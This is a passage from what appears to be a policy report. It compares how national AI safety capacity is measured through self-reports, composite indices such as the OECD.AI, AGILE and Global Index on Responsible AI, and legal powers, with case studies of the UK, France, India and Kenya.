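All these comparisons leave out countries that did not invite outside evaluators. Of the 55 countries with a public evaluation by March 2018, 69 per cent had low or lower-middle incomes, according to *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation*. Among all WHO members, the share was 43 per cent. A government that exaggerates a great deal in its reports has good reason not to invite evaluators, so the average gap between self-reports and outside evaluations could be larger among the countries left out.

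### Whether the scores predicted results in the pandemic

Even an accurate score of a country's laboratories and plans may not show how well it will cope with a disease. COVID-19 let researchers test this. Most used external evaluations or the Global Health Security Index, which outside researchers published in October 2019, instead of governments' own scores.

*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found early in the pandemic that neither the index nor the evaluation score correlated with how fast countries detected COVID-19 or with mortality. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) covered 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, income and altitude, it found that twelve preparedness measures drawn from the external evaluations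 and the index had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died.

Trust was a better predictor of infections. Countries where people trusted one another and their government had fewer of them. If the link is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented about 40 per cent of infections worldwide. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 24 to 51 per cent, and trust may partly be a proxy for other things these countries share.

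*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reviews earlier studies, some of which found that better-prepared countries had more deaths. The main objection to those studies is that better-prepared countries also count deaths more completely. Suppose COVID-19 kills 1,000 people per million in Norvia and 2,000 in Estmark. Norvia's doctors test widely and record 75 per cent of the deaths, while Estmark's record 9 per cent. The official figures are then 750 per million for Norvia and 180 for Estmark, so Norvia's death rate appears to be about four times Estmark's when it is actually half.

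These recording rates are close to real ones. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues estimated in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) that rich countries recorded about 75 per cent of COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. After correcting for incomplete recording and income, and also for age when comparing deaths, they found that a 10 per cent higher index score went with 13.5 per cent fewer infections and 15.7 per cent fewer deaths in the first 100 days. After 300 days the figures were 9.1 and 10.3 per cent, and the result for deaths was no longer clearly different from zero. One of the researchers worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

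However, Bollyky and colleagues also used corrected estimates from the same institute, so under-reporting cannot explain their findings. They covered a longer period, including the vaccine campaigns, and adjusted for more differences between countries. Perhaps preparation helped most in the first months and other factors mattered more later.

An index can also look worse in an early check than in a later one. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores on the index with death rates in major EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates (−0.55).

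WHO designed the external evaluations to help each country plan improvements, not to rank countries or forecast deaths in a global pandemic. Their scores may be more informative about ordinary outbreaks. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites a study of disease threats between 2010 and 2016, in which a 10 per cent increase in capacity scores was associated with 14 to 20 per cent fewer cross-border events.

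### What carries over to AI

Governments will probably rate their own AI progress generously, especially where the question is vague. The gap between their ratings and outsiders' need not be the 13 points found in health reporting, and it could be much larger, because health officials had years of practice and a common form. Experience with that form suggests defining each level by what a visitor could see working, which doesn't depend on officials becoming more honest. As with counts of deaths, comparing totals of AI incidents may make a government look worse because it looks hard for them.

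The health system is hard to copy mainly because AI safety has no agreed list of capacities. WHO's current self-report covers 15 capacities with 35 indicators, all tied to regulations that countries have accepted. The nine topics in the AI audit came from a vote among auditors, and the OECD's principles have no levels. Foreign experts who visited Norvia and Estmark would first have to decide what to score, and whether a country with no AI developers needs the same powers as one where companies build the most advanced models. Every country must be able to detect an outbreak on its own territory, but a dangerous AI model may come from a company abroad.

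Visits every four or five years would also be too rare for AI, as a four-year cycle would be for UNESCO's reports. Researchers also could not yet test the scores against results, as they did with COVID-19, because no AI disaster has struck many countries at once and left comparable records of the damage. Even if one did, a single company's mistake might have caused it, and the countries that suffered most might have had no power over that company.

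Governments could still begin with a few capacities that outsiders can check. Suppose Norvia gives itself 4 out of 5 for access to advanced models before release, because it has signed agreements with all the main developers. Visiting experts ask for the dates of its last five tests and find that three began after the model was already public. The experts and Norvia's officials might disagree about whether that deserves a 2 or a 3, but they would publish the five dates, which readers could compare with Estmark's.

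## How country scores and rankings are calculated, and what they measure

Readers could compare the dates of Norvia's last five tests with Estmark's, but it would be impractical to compare 40 countries on dozens of subjects this way. Universities, think tanks and international organisations therefore combine many facts about each country into a single score, called a composite index, and often rank countries by it. The calculation is short, but it involves several choices that can change which country comes first.

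### From indicators to one score

Index makers usually work in five steps.

1. They choose indicators, the quantities or yes/no questions that will describe each country.
2. They fill in missing values with estimates, which statisticians call imputation.
3. They normalise the indicators, rescaling them to a common range so that euros and test counts can go into the same sum.
4. They give each indicator a weight.
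5. They multiply each rescaled value by its weight and add up the results.

One common way to normalise is the min–max formula, (x − min) / (max − min), where x is the country's value and min and max are the lowest and highest values on the scale. The formula turns the lowest value into 0 and the highest into 1. For two indicators with rescaled values y₁ and y₂ and weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the country's score is w₁y₁ + w₂y₂. Each additional indicator adds another term.

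Suppose an AI safety index has two indicators, each on a scale from 0 to 20. Country A has published 20 policy documents and completed 4 tests of AI models. Country B has published 8 documents and completed 16 tests.

| | Documents | Rescaled | Tests | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Country B | 8 | 0.4 | 16 | 0.8 |

With equal weights, A scores 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, and B scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60. Unequal weights would give them different scores.

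| Weight on documents | Weight on tests | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

A leads if documents get more than half the weight, and B leads if tests do, so the ranking depends entirely on which indicator the index makers think matters more. If one country had been ahead on both indicators, it would have led under any choice of weights.

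The endpoints of the scale also affect the ranking. Suppose a third country joins the index with 40 documents, and the index makers extend the document scale to 40. A's document score is now 0.5 and B's is 0.2. With equal weights, A's overall score falls to 0.35 and B's to 0.50, so B is ahead although neither country has done anything new.

Missing values can have an even larger effect. Suppose A has never published its number of tests. If the index makers enter a zero, A scores 0.50. If they use B's value, A scores 0.90. If they assume that A does as well on tests as on documents, A scores 1.00. The true score is 0.60, so A gains by withholding the number under two of the three rules.

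### Who makes and pays for three of the indices

Three recent indices relate more closely to AI safety than most. On 19 February, the OECD (2026) published a technical paper on its new OECD.AI Index, which uses 28 indicators, all specific to AI. The index currently covers only OECD members, which leaves out China, India and Singapore.

OECD staff prepared the index with an expert group that met eight times over two years. They also presented the method and results five times to the working party where governments discuss AI, according to the OECD. An earlier project page, OECD's *AI Index*, listed a "government-endorsed methodology" among the project's aims. Delegates from the assessed countries could therefore comment on the method before publication. Their involvement may lead governments to take the results more seriously, but it probably also makes it harder to include an indicator on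 which many of them would do badly. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which supports some of UNESCO's readiness assessments, paid for the work and had its own experts in the group.

Four Chinese research organisations, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, produce the AGILE Index. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores 40 countries on 43 indicators. A national science programme and Beijing's science commission funded the researchers. They collect their data from public sources rather than from a survey of governments. These sources include policy documents, a database of computer science papers, opinion polls, and Hugging Face and GitHub, platforms where developers share models and code.

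China came first in the 2025 edition and the United States second. A quarter of the score is for AI research, infrastructure and industry, and China would do well on those in any index, so its first place does not show that the funding helped it. The team publishes its scoring rules, so a critic can look for points that China did not deserve.

The Global Index on Responsible AI covers far more countries, 135 in its second edition. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, released it in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria. The center's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that the center hired one local expert in each country to collect evidence, and that together they produced more than 68,000 data points. Civil society organisations working on digital rights helped validate the framework.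 Norway ranked first, followed by Italy and Ireland. Most of the money came from Canadian and British public funds, so this index also has support from governments it assesses. The first edition, in 2024, had a broader group of funders that included the American aid agency, with support from France, according to IDRC, the Canadian research funder behind both editions.

| | OECD.AI Index | AGILE Index 2025 | Global Index on Responsible AI, second edition |
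|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | OECD members | 40 | 135 |
| Main sources | Existing and new OECD indicators | Public documents, databases, polls | Evidence from one local expert per country |
| Funding | American charity | Chinese public funds | Mainly Canadian and British public funds |
| Part played by assessed governments | Delegates discussed the method and results | China funds it; the data are public | Canada and Britain help to fund it |

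### Which indicators concern safety

The OECD built its index on the five recommendations to governments in its AI principles, which cover research and development, an inclusive "ecosystem" for AI, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. The safety principle is not one of these five, so no component of the index is devoted to it. Safety laws or joint work on testing would fit under policy or cooperation, but they would be scored together with everything else a government does in those areas.

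The OECD originally planned a wider index. Its project page said the index would cover all ten principles, include as many countries as possible and inform the 2024 review of the principles, but the index came out nearly two years after that review. The design allows the OECD to add indicators later, according to a Ukrainian summary, the National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026), so safety could still get its own component.

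The AGILE Index has more on safety. Its four equally weighted parts, or "pillars", cover a country's AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. Several indicators bear on safety:

- how many AI incidents people have documented in the country, which lowers the score;
- whether the government has a system for assessing the impact of AI;
- whether it has national standards and certification;
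- which international agreements it has joined, including the Bletchley declaration and the Network;
- how many research papers on AI safety and security come from the country, and what share of its AI papers they make up.

The effectiveness pillar includes public opinion, women's share of AI research, internet use by older people, and the number of influential open models and datasets. No indicator in that pillar or the instruments pillar counts dangers that a government has reduced or tests of advanced models.

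Zeng and colleagues count open models in a country's favour, presumably because researchers can inspect and adapt them. But nobody can withdraw an open model after its release if it turns out to be good at hacking. A Chinese or American company that released such a model could raise its country's score for governance effectiveness while increasing the risk of cyberattacks.

Documented incidents roughly doubled in 2024, but better recording can raise the incident count and make a country look worse, as with deaths from COVID-19.

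The Global Index on Responsible AI emphasizes human rights, and "Trust and Safety" is one of its five dimensions. The index reports that rules on AI safety and security were among the fastest-growing, but that many dealt with technical safeguards. Only 49 of the 135 countries had a framework on misinformation and violence facilitated by AI. In 35 countries, the researchers found credible evidence that the government had misused AI. Few systems that describe national AI policy record harm done by the state that wrote the policy, and governments are unlikely to include such harm in their own progress reports.

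The first edition had a narrower measure of technical safety. *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results*, published by the Georgian civil society group IDFI, reports that 38 countries in that edition, or 28 per cent, had taken effective measures to secure AI systems. A quarter had binding documents on the subject. The center's ten main findings from the second edition do not mention tests of the most advanced models.

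### Filling gaps, setting scales and choosing weights

Zeng and colleagues fill gaps in the data in a fixed order. If a country had a value last year, they multiply it by the average growth of that indicator across all countries. Otherwise, they score the indicator from the country's available data and use that score in place of the missing item. If a whole indicator is missing, they use the average of the country's related indicators, and they do the same at each higher level up to the pillar.

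The second rule gave country A a perfect score. Filling a gap with a country's own average leaves that average unchanged, so the rule effectively ignores missing data. This is reasonable when data are missing by chance, but the score will be too high if a government has kept quiet about something it does badly, and too low if a country's best work is unpublished.

For many quantities they normalise with a different formula, 25 × (x − μ) / σ + 50, where μ is the average of all countries and σ measures their spread. (They call σ the variance, but the formula makes sense only with its square root, the standard deviation.) An average country gets 50, and a country one standard deviation above the average gets 75. They cap scores at 100, so a country two standard deviations above the average scores the same as one four above. Where a few countries have such high values that the rest would get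 nearly identical scores, they repeat the calculation in stages.

Under this formula, a country's score depends on which other countries are in the index. AGILE grew from 14 countries in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which changed the averages, so scores from the two years are not on the same scale. Zeng and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing the ranks of the original 14 countries.

Where a country's size affects its score, they average its score for the total with its score per person or per unit of GDP. A country that scores 5 for its total and 3 per person, for example, receives 4. The average combines how much a country does with how much it does for its size, so it is not a clear measure of either.

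Zeng and colleagues average indicators into 17 "dimensions", dimensions into four pillars, and pillars into the final score, so an indicator counts for less when it shares its dimension with others. The indicator for having an AI governance body is the only one in its dimension, and the pillar on instruments has seven dimensions, so this indicator is worth 1/7 of the pillar and 1/28 of the total. The indicator for having an AI strategy shares its dimension with three others, so it is worth a quarter as much, or 1/112 of the total.

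Averaging the pillars also conflicts with the index's design principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". A country with 90 points for AI development and 50 for governance instruments has the same average as a country with the scores reversed. The first has powerful AI and weak rules, which is the mismatch the principle is meant to avoid. The total score doesn't show this mismatch, but Zeng and colleagues separately label such countries "Governance Shortfallers", and give Ireland, Israel and New Zealand as examples.

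The Global Center relies less on calculation to handle missing information because its experts search for evidence in each country. A local expert can find ministry guidance that never reached an international database and read it in the original language. But each country has only one expert, so 135 people have to judge what counts as evidence. The Network's joint tests showed that graders can disagree even about the same answers from the same model. If an expert finds nothing, the government may have done nothing, or it may not have published what it did.

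The OECD describes its procedures for imputation, normalisation, weighting and aggregation in the technical paper. The index has results for 2023 and 2024. The OECD plans to update it yearly but advises care in comparing years because the indicators and data may change. In notes on the live data on the same website, it also warns that methods for measuring AI are still evolving and that problems of definition can affect results.

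### Whether more documents mean a higher score

In the example with countries A and B, each new document adds 0.025 to a country's score under equal weights, up to a limit of 20 documents. A government could therefore score 0.50 without testing any models. The real indices have different rules, so each is worth checking separately.

AGILE gives 100 points for having a national AI strategy and nothing extra for second or third versions. Three further questions cover whether the strategy has concrete plans or targets, mentions training and deals with ethics. A government that had no strategy and published one with all three features would gain about 3.6 points out of 100 overall, assuming the team uses plain averages, as its description suggests. The government would gain these points for the text alone, before officials had carried out any of the plan.

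However, a country earns no extra points for publishing more than one strategy. All 40 countries now have one, so that question no longer separates them. Governments can still gain points from other texts, such as a set of principles, a law on self-driving cars or a signature on an international declaration. Most of these are also scored with yes/no questions, which limits how many points they can add.

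Publishing more research papers earns a country more points, up to the indicator's cap of 100, but the method for identifying relevant papers is crude. Zeng and colleagues count an AI paper as governance research if its title contains certain words, including "transparency" and "privacy", so a paper called "Measuring the transparency of glass with neural networks" would count.

Scores for laws can overstate or understate a country's progress. A country gets 100 points for a comprehensive AI law in force and 50 for a published draft. Countries that apply a regional law also get 100, so every EU member in the index gets full marks for the AI Act, regardless of its progress in setting up the authorities to enforce it. South Korea got 50 because its law had passed but had not taken effect.

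The United States fell behind China mainly because of its more lenient policy on AI legislation, according to Zeng and colleagues, who give the repeal of the executive order on safe AI as an example. Dropping from 100 to 50 on that one question would cost about 0.6 of a point overall. It would cost the same whether American agencies had stopped testing models or were testing twice as many. (The appendix on method still uses the United States as an example of a country with a comprehensive law in force and a score of 100, which contradicts the explanation for its fall.)

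The Global Center has done the most to distinguish having a framework from implementing it. In the second edition, its researchers recorded whether each country had a framework on each subject and whether there was evidence that anyone had implemented it. They found such evidence in 55 per cent of cases with an active framework, and in 45 per cent of cases in the Global South. A case is one subject in one country, so a government with frameworks on children's rights and on AI literacy contributes two.

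Evidence of implementation varies widely by subject. Of 55 countries with a framework on children's rights and AI, 27 showed such evidence. In Africa, experts found it for 66 per cent of frameworks on work and skills but only 20 per cent of those on ethics and sustainability. Governments may find it easier to run a training course than to enforce an ethical principle, and a course also leaves more evidence.

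Counting frameworks can also miss real work. In AI literacy, 71 countries had a framework while 106 showed some activity, so at least 35 were active without one.

The 55 per cent figure is the best available estimate of how often an AI policy leads to visible action, but action here includes budgets, consultations and new institutions, which are inputs and outputs in the terms used for Norvia's chatbot. A safety framework with a budget and an oversight body would count as implemented even if the body had never found a fault. A new document can therefore still help a country in this index, but the country gets credit for implementation only if its government also acts on the document.

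A diligent contact point can increase the number of entries a country has in the OECD's policy database. How much this affects the country's score on the OECD's index depends on how much the index uses the database. The OECD states that the index focuses on policies, institutions and related conditions and is not an absolute measure of implementation.

*Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (World Economic Forum, 2025) draws a similar distinction from the AGILE results. It notes that many middle-income countries show "policy intent" but have trouble with enforcement and coordination.

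Some governments may be adapting to the scoring. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) argues that they "invest for the index" by publishing glossy strategies, chasing patents or setting up showcase institutions. The paper gives examples but doesn't test the claim. One example is Singapore, which put AI governance at the centre of government but could easily have done so for other reasons. Governments still have an incentive to invest this way, and it is strongest where a cheap document earns as many points as an expensive programme.

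### How far the indices agree

Indices that measure the same thing well should give similar results. EUROSAI tested this for ten countries in an appendix to the parallel audit, comparing parts of three indices rather than their total scores. The three were the Government AI Readiness Index from Oxford Insights, a consultancy; the Global AI Index from Tortoise, a British media company; and the Global Innovation Index from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

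Oxford Insights gives scores, where higher is better, while the auditors used ranks from the other two, where lower is better. A correlation close to −1 between the scores and either set of ranks therefore means strong agreement.

| Part of the Oxford index | Part of another index | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Technology sector | Tortoise: innovation | −0.95 |
| Technology sector | Global Innovation Index: knowledge outputs | −0.88 |
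| Technology sector | Global Innovation Index: human capital | −0.87 |
| Data and infrastructure | Global Innovation Index: business sophistication | −0.71 |
| Data and infrastructure | Global Innovation Index: knowledge outputs | −0.63 |
| Data and infrastructure | Tortoise: innovation | −0.53 |
| Data and infrastructure | Global Innovation Index: infrastructure | −0.32 |

The two measures with "infrastructure" in their names agree least. The auditors took this as a sign that infrastructure alone poorly predicts a country's results. A simpler explanation is that the two indices define infrastructure differently, since Oxford's measure also covers the availability of data and how well the data represent the population.

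Ten countries are too few for much confidence in either explanation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the −0.32 correlation runs from strong agreement (−0.79) to moderate disagreement (0.39). The −0.95 correlation is more certain, with an interval from about −0.80 to −0.99. EUROSAI lists three more high correlations, but they are between parts of the Global Innovation Index, so they are not evidence that different indices agree.

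Levy Yeyati compared more indices across more countries. He began with five, from Oxford Insights, Tortoise, Stanford University, the OECD (an older index of digital development) and the IMF, an international lender to governments. The average correlation between pairs was 0.47. When he added AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI, the average fell to 0.33. (He wrote before the second edition of the Global Index came out.)

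| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
| AGILE and IMF | 0.72 |
| AGILE and Oxford | 0.50 |
| Tortoise and the OECD's digital index | 0.05 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 |

Levy Yeyati writes the average correlations as percentages. A correlation of 47 per cent, or 0.47, means that a straight-line relationship with one index accounts for about 22 per cent (0.47 squared) of the variation in the other. It doesn't mean that the indices agree 47 per cent of the time.

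Much of the disagreement between the indices is legitimate because they measure different things. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares an index of governments' readiness to use AI in public services with one of investment and innovation and another of responsible AI. A country with many AI companies may not protect human rights well. This would explain how China can rank first in AGILE but only fifth in Asia in the Global Index on Responsible AI, behind the Kyrgyz Republic.

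Differences in subject don't fully explain why the indices disagree. Levy Yeyati also compared only the parts of six indices that cover innovation and research, and the average correlation was still no higher than 0.58. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from differences in data, dates and the countries included.

### Why agreement does not prove validity

An index is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Two indices can agree perfectly without being valid. Suppose two organisations each publish an "AI safety index" by counting documents in the same public database. Country A scores higher than country B in both, and the correlation between the indices across all countries is 1. A reader might conclude that two independent sources have confirmed A's lead in AI safety, although neither organisation examined any safety tests.

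Real indices share sources in a similar way. *Global Indicators and AI Policy*, a peer-reviewed study, found that global indices "overlap conceptually and actively share data". AGILE takes part of its score for a country's governance environment from readiness scores in other indices, and it also includes OECD data on digital skills and internet use. AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI both turn parts of UNESCO's Recommendation into indicators. Experts from Stanford, which publishes its own index, served in the OECD's expert group. None of this is improper, and reusing good data saves money. But the more the indices have in common, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that their scores are right.

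Two indices could also be correlated because both partly track national income, even if neither measured safety. Rich countries tend to have more researchers, faster computers and more lawyers to draft AI policy. In Levy Yeyati's figures, GDP per head has a correlation of 0.70 with both AGILE's measure of AI development and the IMF's measure of innovation and economic integration.

An index that measured AI safety well would probably disagree with the others, because most of them measure something else, so disagreement doesn't prove that an index is faulty. A better test is whether countries with high scores later have fewer or smaller harms. Researchers tried to establish this for pandemic preparedness, but the records needed to test it for AI don't exist.

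### Transparency and robustness checks

Index makers know about most of these problems. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Parli, Etchemendy and colleagues, 2024) describes an online tool from Stanford that compares 36 countries on 42 indicators, all from public data. A panel of experts set the default weights, but to address the objection about weights, the tool lets users change them and see how the ranking changes. With such a tool, a reader could quickly see that the ranking of countries A and B depends on the weights.

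The IMF's AI Preparedness Index is a simple average of four dimensions. To check the index, IMF staff recalculated it with principal component analysis, which derives the weights from the way the indicators vary together, and got equivalent results. This suggests that the ranking does not depend on using a simple average.

This kind of check is easiest to pass when the indicators are correlated. If countries with good internet access also tend to have skilled workers and strong institutions, almost any weights will give nearly the same order. The check would fail for A and B because the country that is ahead on documents is behind on tests. Passing shows only that the result is stable for the chosen indicators, not that they were the right ones.

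OECD staff also tested how robust their results were and how sensitive they were to the choices made in building the index. They state that the index is "not intended as a country ranking". It is meant to show each country's relative strengths and weaknesses, and separate pages cover the five components. This is more useful than a league table because a government can act on a low score for skills, but can't tell from a low total where to start. Newspapers will probably still rank countries by score, since anyone can sort the results.

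Zeng and colleagues combine several sources for the same indicator where they can, so an error in one has less effect. The Global Center publishes its country-level data and method online, so a government or local campaigner can challenge a particular judgement. AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI* describes the index, which the programme funds, as an independent benchmark that should encourage governments to strengthen their commitments.

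Readers can use this kind of openness to correct a wrong entry or try different weights, but they can't use it to fill in an indicator that nobody collected. A user of the Stanford tool who cares mainly about dangerous models could move all the weight to research on responsible AI. But someone would have to count completed tests in every country, using the same definition of a test, before the user could reward country B for its 16 tests.

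## Four countries followed through the reports

Nobody has counted completed tests in every country, but public documents are enough for a smaller comparison of four countries on five questions. The United Kingdom, France, India and Kenya differ in ways that make them hard to compare. The United Kingdom has a large testing institute with no legal powers, France shares its powers with the EU, India is paying companies to build Indian models, and Kenya belongs to the Network but has no AI safety institute.

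Each date in the table is the date of the source or the period it covers. A dash again means the information was missing as of early December 2026.

| Question | United Kingdom | France | India | Kenya | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which body is responsible? | AI Security Institute (November 2026) | INESIA, a partnership of four public bodies (January 2025) | AI Safety Institute, a hub with partner institutions (March 2026) | Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy (April 2026) | After adjustment: similar names cover different jobs |
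| Can it legally demand an advanced model for safety tests? | No (November 2026) | INESIA cannot, but the EU's AI Office can (August 2026) | National guidelines give no such power (February 2026) | No, and a Senate committee wants the AI bill shelved (December 2026) | Yes: the same point of law in all four |
| What does it spend? | £66 million a year on the institute (undated) | €1.1 billion on the whole AI strategy (2023–25) | ₹1,000 crore budgeted for the whole IndiaAI Mission (2026–27) | Sh152 billion estimated for the whole AI strategy (2025–30) | No: only Britain's figure is for safety |
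| What has it tested or enforced? | More than 30 advanced models tested (July 2026) | More than 1,500 evaluations of all kinds of AI by one partner (February 2025) | Research on bias, privacy and "machine unlearning" (February 2026) | Ten tasks written for a joint test (July 2025) | No: each country counts something else |
| What evidence shows an effect? | Over 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems found and fixed (October 2026) | – | – | – | No: only one country has an entry |

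### The reasons for each verdict

The four responsible bodies are of different kinds. Britain's institute is a single organisation. France inaugurated INESIA, its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, on 31 January 2025. It brings together the national testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, which analyses online platforms for the state (LNE, 2025).

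The status of India's institute is harder to establish. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced it as a hub around which universities and companies would take up projects. A year later, in February, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) still listed an AI Safety Institute among the new bodies it recommended, so someone who had read only that document would have concluded that India did not have one. The next month, New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described the institute as already at work.

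Kenya's national contact point named the ministry in an OECD database entry, *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026). CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports in *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan* that the strategy includes plans for safety audits and "potentially" an AI risk and safety institute.

Readers can compare the countries in this row once they replace the names with functions, such as testing models or coordinating ministries. Kenya and Britain look much alike on coordination. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* describes Kenya's cabinet committee on AI, and Andy Burnham announced a British one on 30 November 2026.

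Only the British figure in the spending row is for safety work. The AI Security Institute puts its own funding at £66 million a year, slightly more than the £60 million a year in the government's four-year plan. The French €1.1 billion comes from a Court of Auditors report on Vie publique, an official information site, and covers a phase of the AI strategy meant to spread AI through the economy. India's ₹1,000 crore, roughly $100 million, is for a programme that also pays for computing power and training, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), from an Indian think tank. (A crore is ten million.)

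Kenya's Sh152 billion, or about $1.18 billion, is the estimated cost of a strategy that the government had not yet found the money for, as The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* reported. Spread over five years, it comes to about $240 million a year. The British institute's £66 million is about $88 million, so treating Kenya's estimate as spending would make Kenya seem to spend more than twice as much on AI safety as Britain.

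The other three governments have not said how much of the money is for safety, so recalculating the figures can't fix this row. In France, the Sénat recorded 18 new posts in the 2026 budget for the SGDSN, the defence and security secretariat that helps to run INESIA, but possibly none of them are for AI.

The entries in the testing row are just as hard to compare. LNE's 1,500 evaluations are about fifty times the British institute's 30 models, but LNE has worked on AI for more than 15 years and has evaluated language, image and robotics systems, most of them presumably much simpler than the models the British institute tests. India's entry is a list of research subjects, including machine unlearning (making a trained model forget something), from a ministry release that the Lokmat Times quoted. Kenya contributed tasks that Singapore then ran.

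Britain's entry under effects comes from the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In two pilots, advanced AI helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems. Fixing a weakness is closer to an outcome than completing a test, but the Cabinet Office did not say how serious the weaknesses were. The pilots also provide evidence about using AI for defence rather than about making AI models safer.

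The government has been vaguer about the models themselves. Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The annual report that summer gave the number as "dozens".

### How legal powers change the answers

Answers to the legal question are the most comparable across countries because anyone can check them in published law. But a country with a "yes" in that row does not necessarily see more models than one with a "no".

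Britain's access to models depends on the goodwill of companies and of Washington. In September 2026 the White House wanted new models held back from British testers so that American systems would be secure first, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute for the second time in a month. By 11 October the Americans had reversed their decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A day later the British government confirmed that its institute was testing the latest models, although British law had not changed during this period.

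Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can require the provider of a general-purpose model to open it for evaluation, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse. A request from the White House would not remove that power. But the power applies mainly to models already on the EU market, whereas the British institute often sees models before release under a voluntary arrangement. That arrangement, while it lasts, may be more useful to an official who wants to stop a dangerous model from coming out, but one who suspects a company of hiding something needs the legal power.

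In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a British regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group described the AI Security Institute's technical capacity as world-class but disconnected from regulatory action.

France's "yes" also applies to the other 26 EU members, including those that have done little to set up their own authorities. If the AI Office examines a model, every member could fairly mention it in its national report, and adding up those reports would count one evaluation 27 times. But if France left it out, its report would omit the strongest legal protection French people have against a dangerous model. The EU's single report under the Council of Europe treaty will at least avoid the double counting.

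In Kenya and India, much of the relevant law does not mention AI. The accounting firm EY (2026) notes that general legislation, mainly the Data Protection Act, has so far shaped Kenya's rules on AI. Suppose a lender in Nairobi uses AI to decide who gets a loan and feeds it customers' phone records without their permission. The data protection regulator then orders the lender to stop. The regulator has dealt with a harmful AI system, but it files the case under data protection, so someone searching for AI enforcement in Kenya would not find it.

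India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 have a similar effect. They require social media platforms to act promptly against misinformation and deepfakes, and platforms that don't comply are liable, according to New India Samachar. A year of enforcement might prevent a good deal of harm from AI, but it would appear in statistics about platforms, which wouldn't show whether India can examine an advanced model.

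Kenya's AI bill would have made the country's AI safety work easier for foreigners to see. It would have created an independent AI Commissioner and set stricter duties for high-risk systems. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that a Senate committee rejected the bill in October because its harsh penalties and compliance rules might stifle local innovation. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee thought legislation should wait.

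The lender in Nairobi faces the same regulator either way. But if the bill had become law, Kenya would probably have gained points in any index that rewards AI laws, even before the new commissioner had hired anyone.

### How capacity changes them

Advanced AI developers are unevenly spread across the four countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Burnham spoke to its head and the head of Anthropic on the same Saturday in November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Mistral has its headquarters in Paris. Indian companies such as Sarvam are building models with public money. Microsoft, Google and IBM run research laboratories in Kenya (International Science Council, 2026), but they make their main decisions about advanced models elsewhere.

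The question of how many domestic developers have agreed to testing can therefore be answered in Britain and France but is almost meaningless in Kenya. Asking whether anyone has tested the models that a country's hospitals and banks use makes sense in all four countries, and Kenya could answer yes based on another country's tests.

Computing power is also hard to compare. The British institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. India announced more than 18,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, in January 2025. One figure is in pounds and the other in chips, but the bigger problem is that neither shows how much computing goes to safety work. More than 85 per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's computing subsidy has gone towards building Indian generative models, according to the Takshashila Institution. India could therefore have far more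 chips than Britain and still have few available for safety tests.

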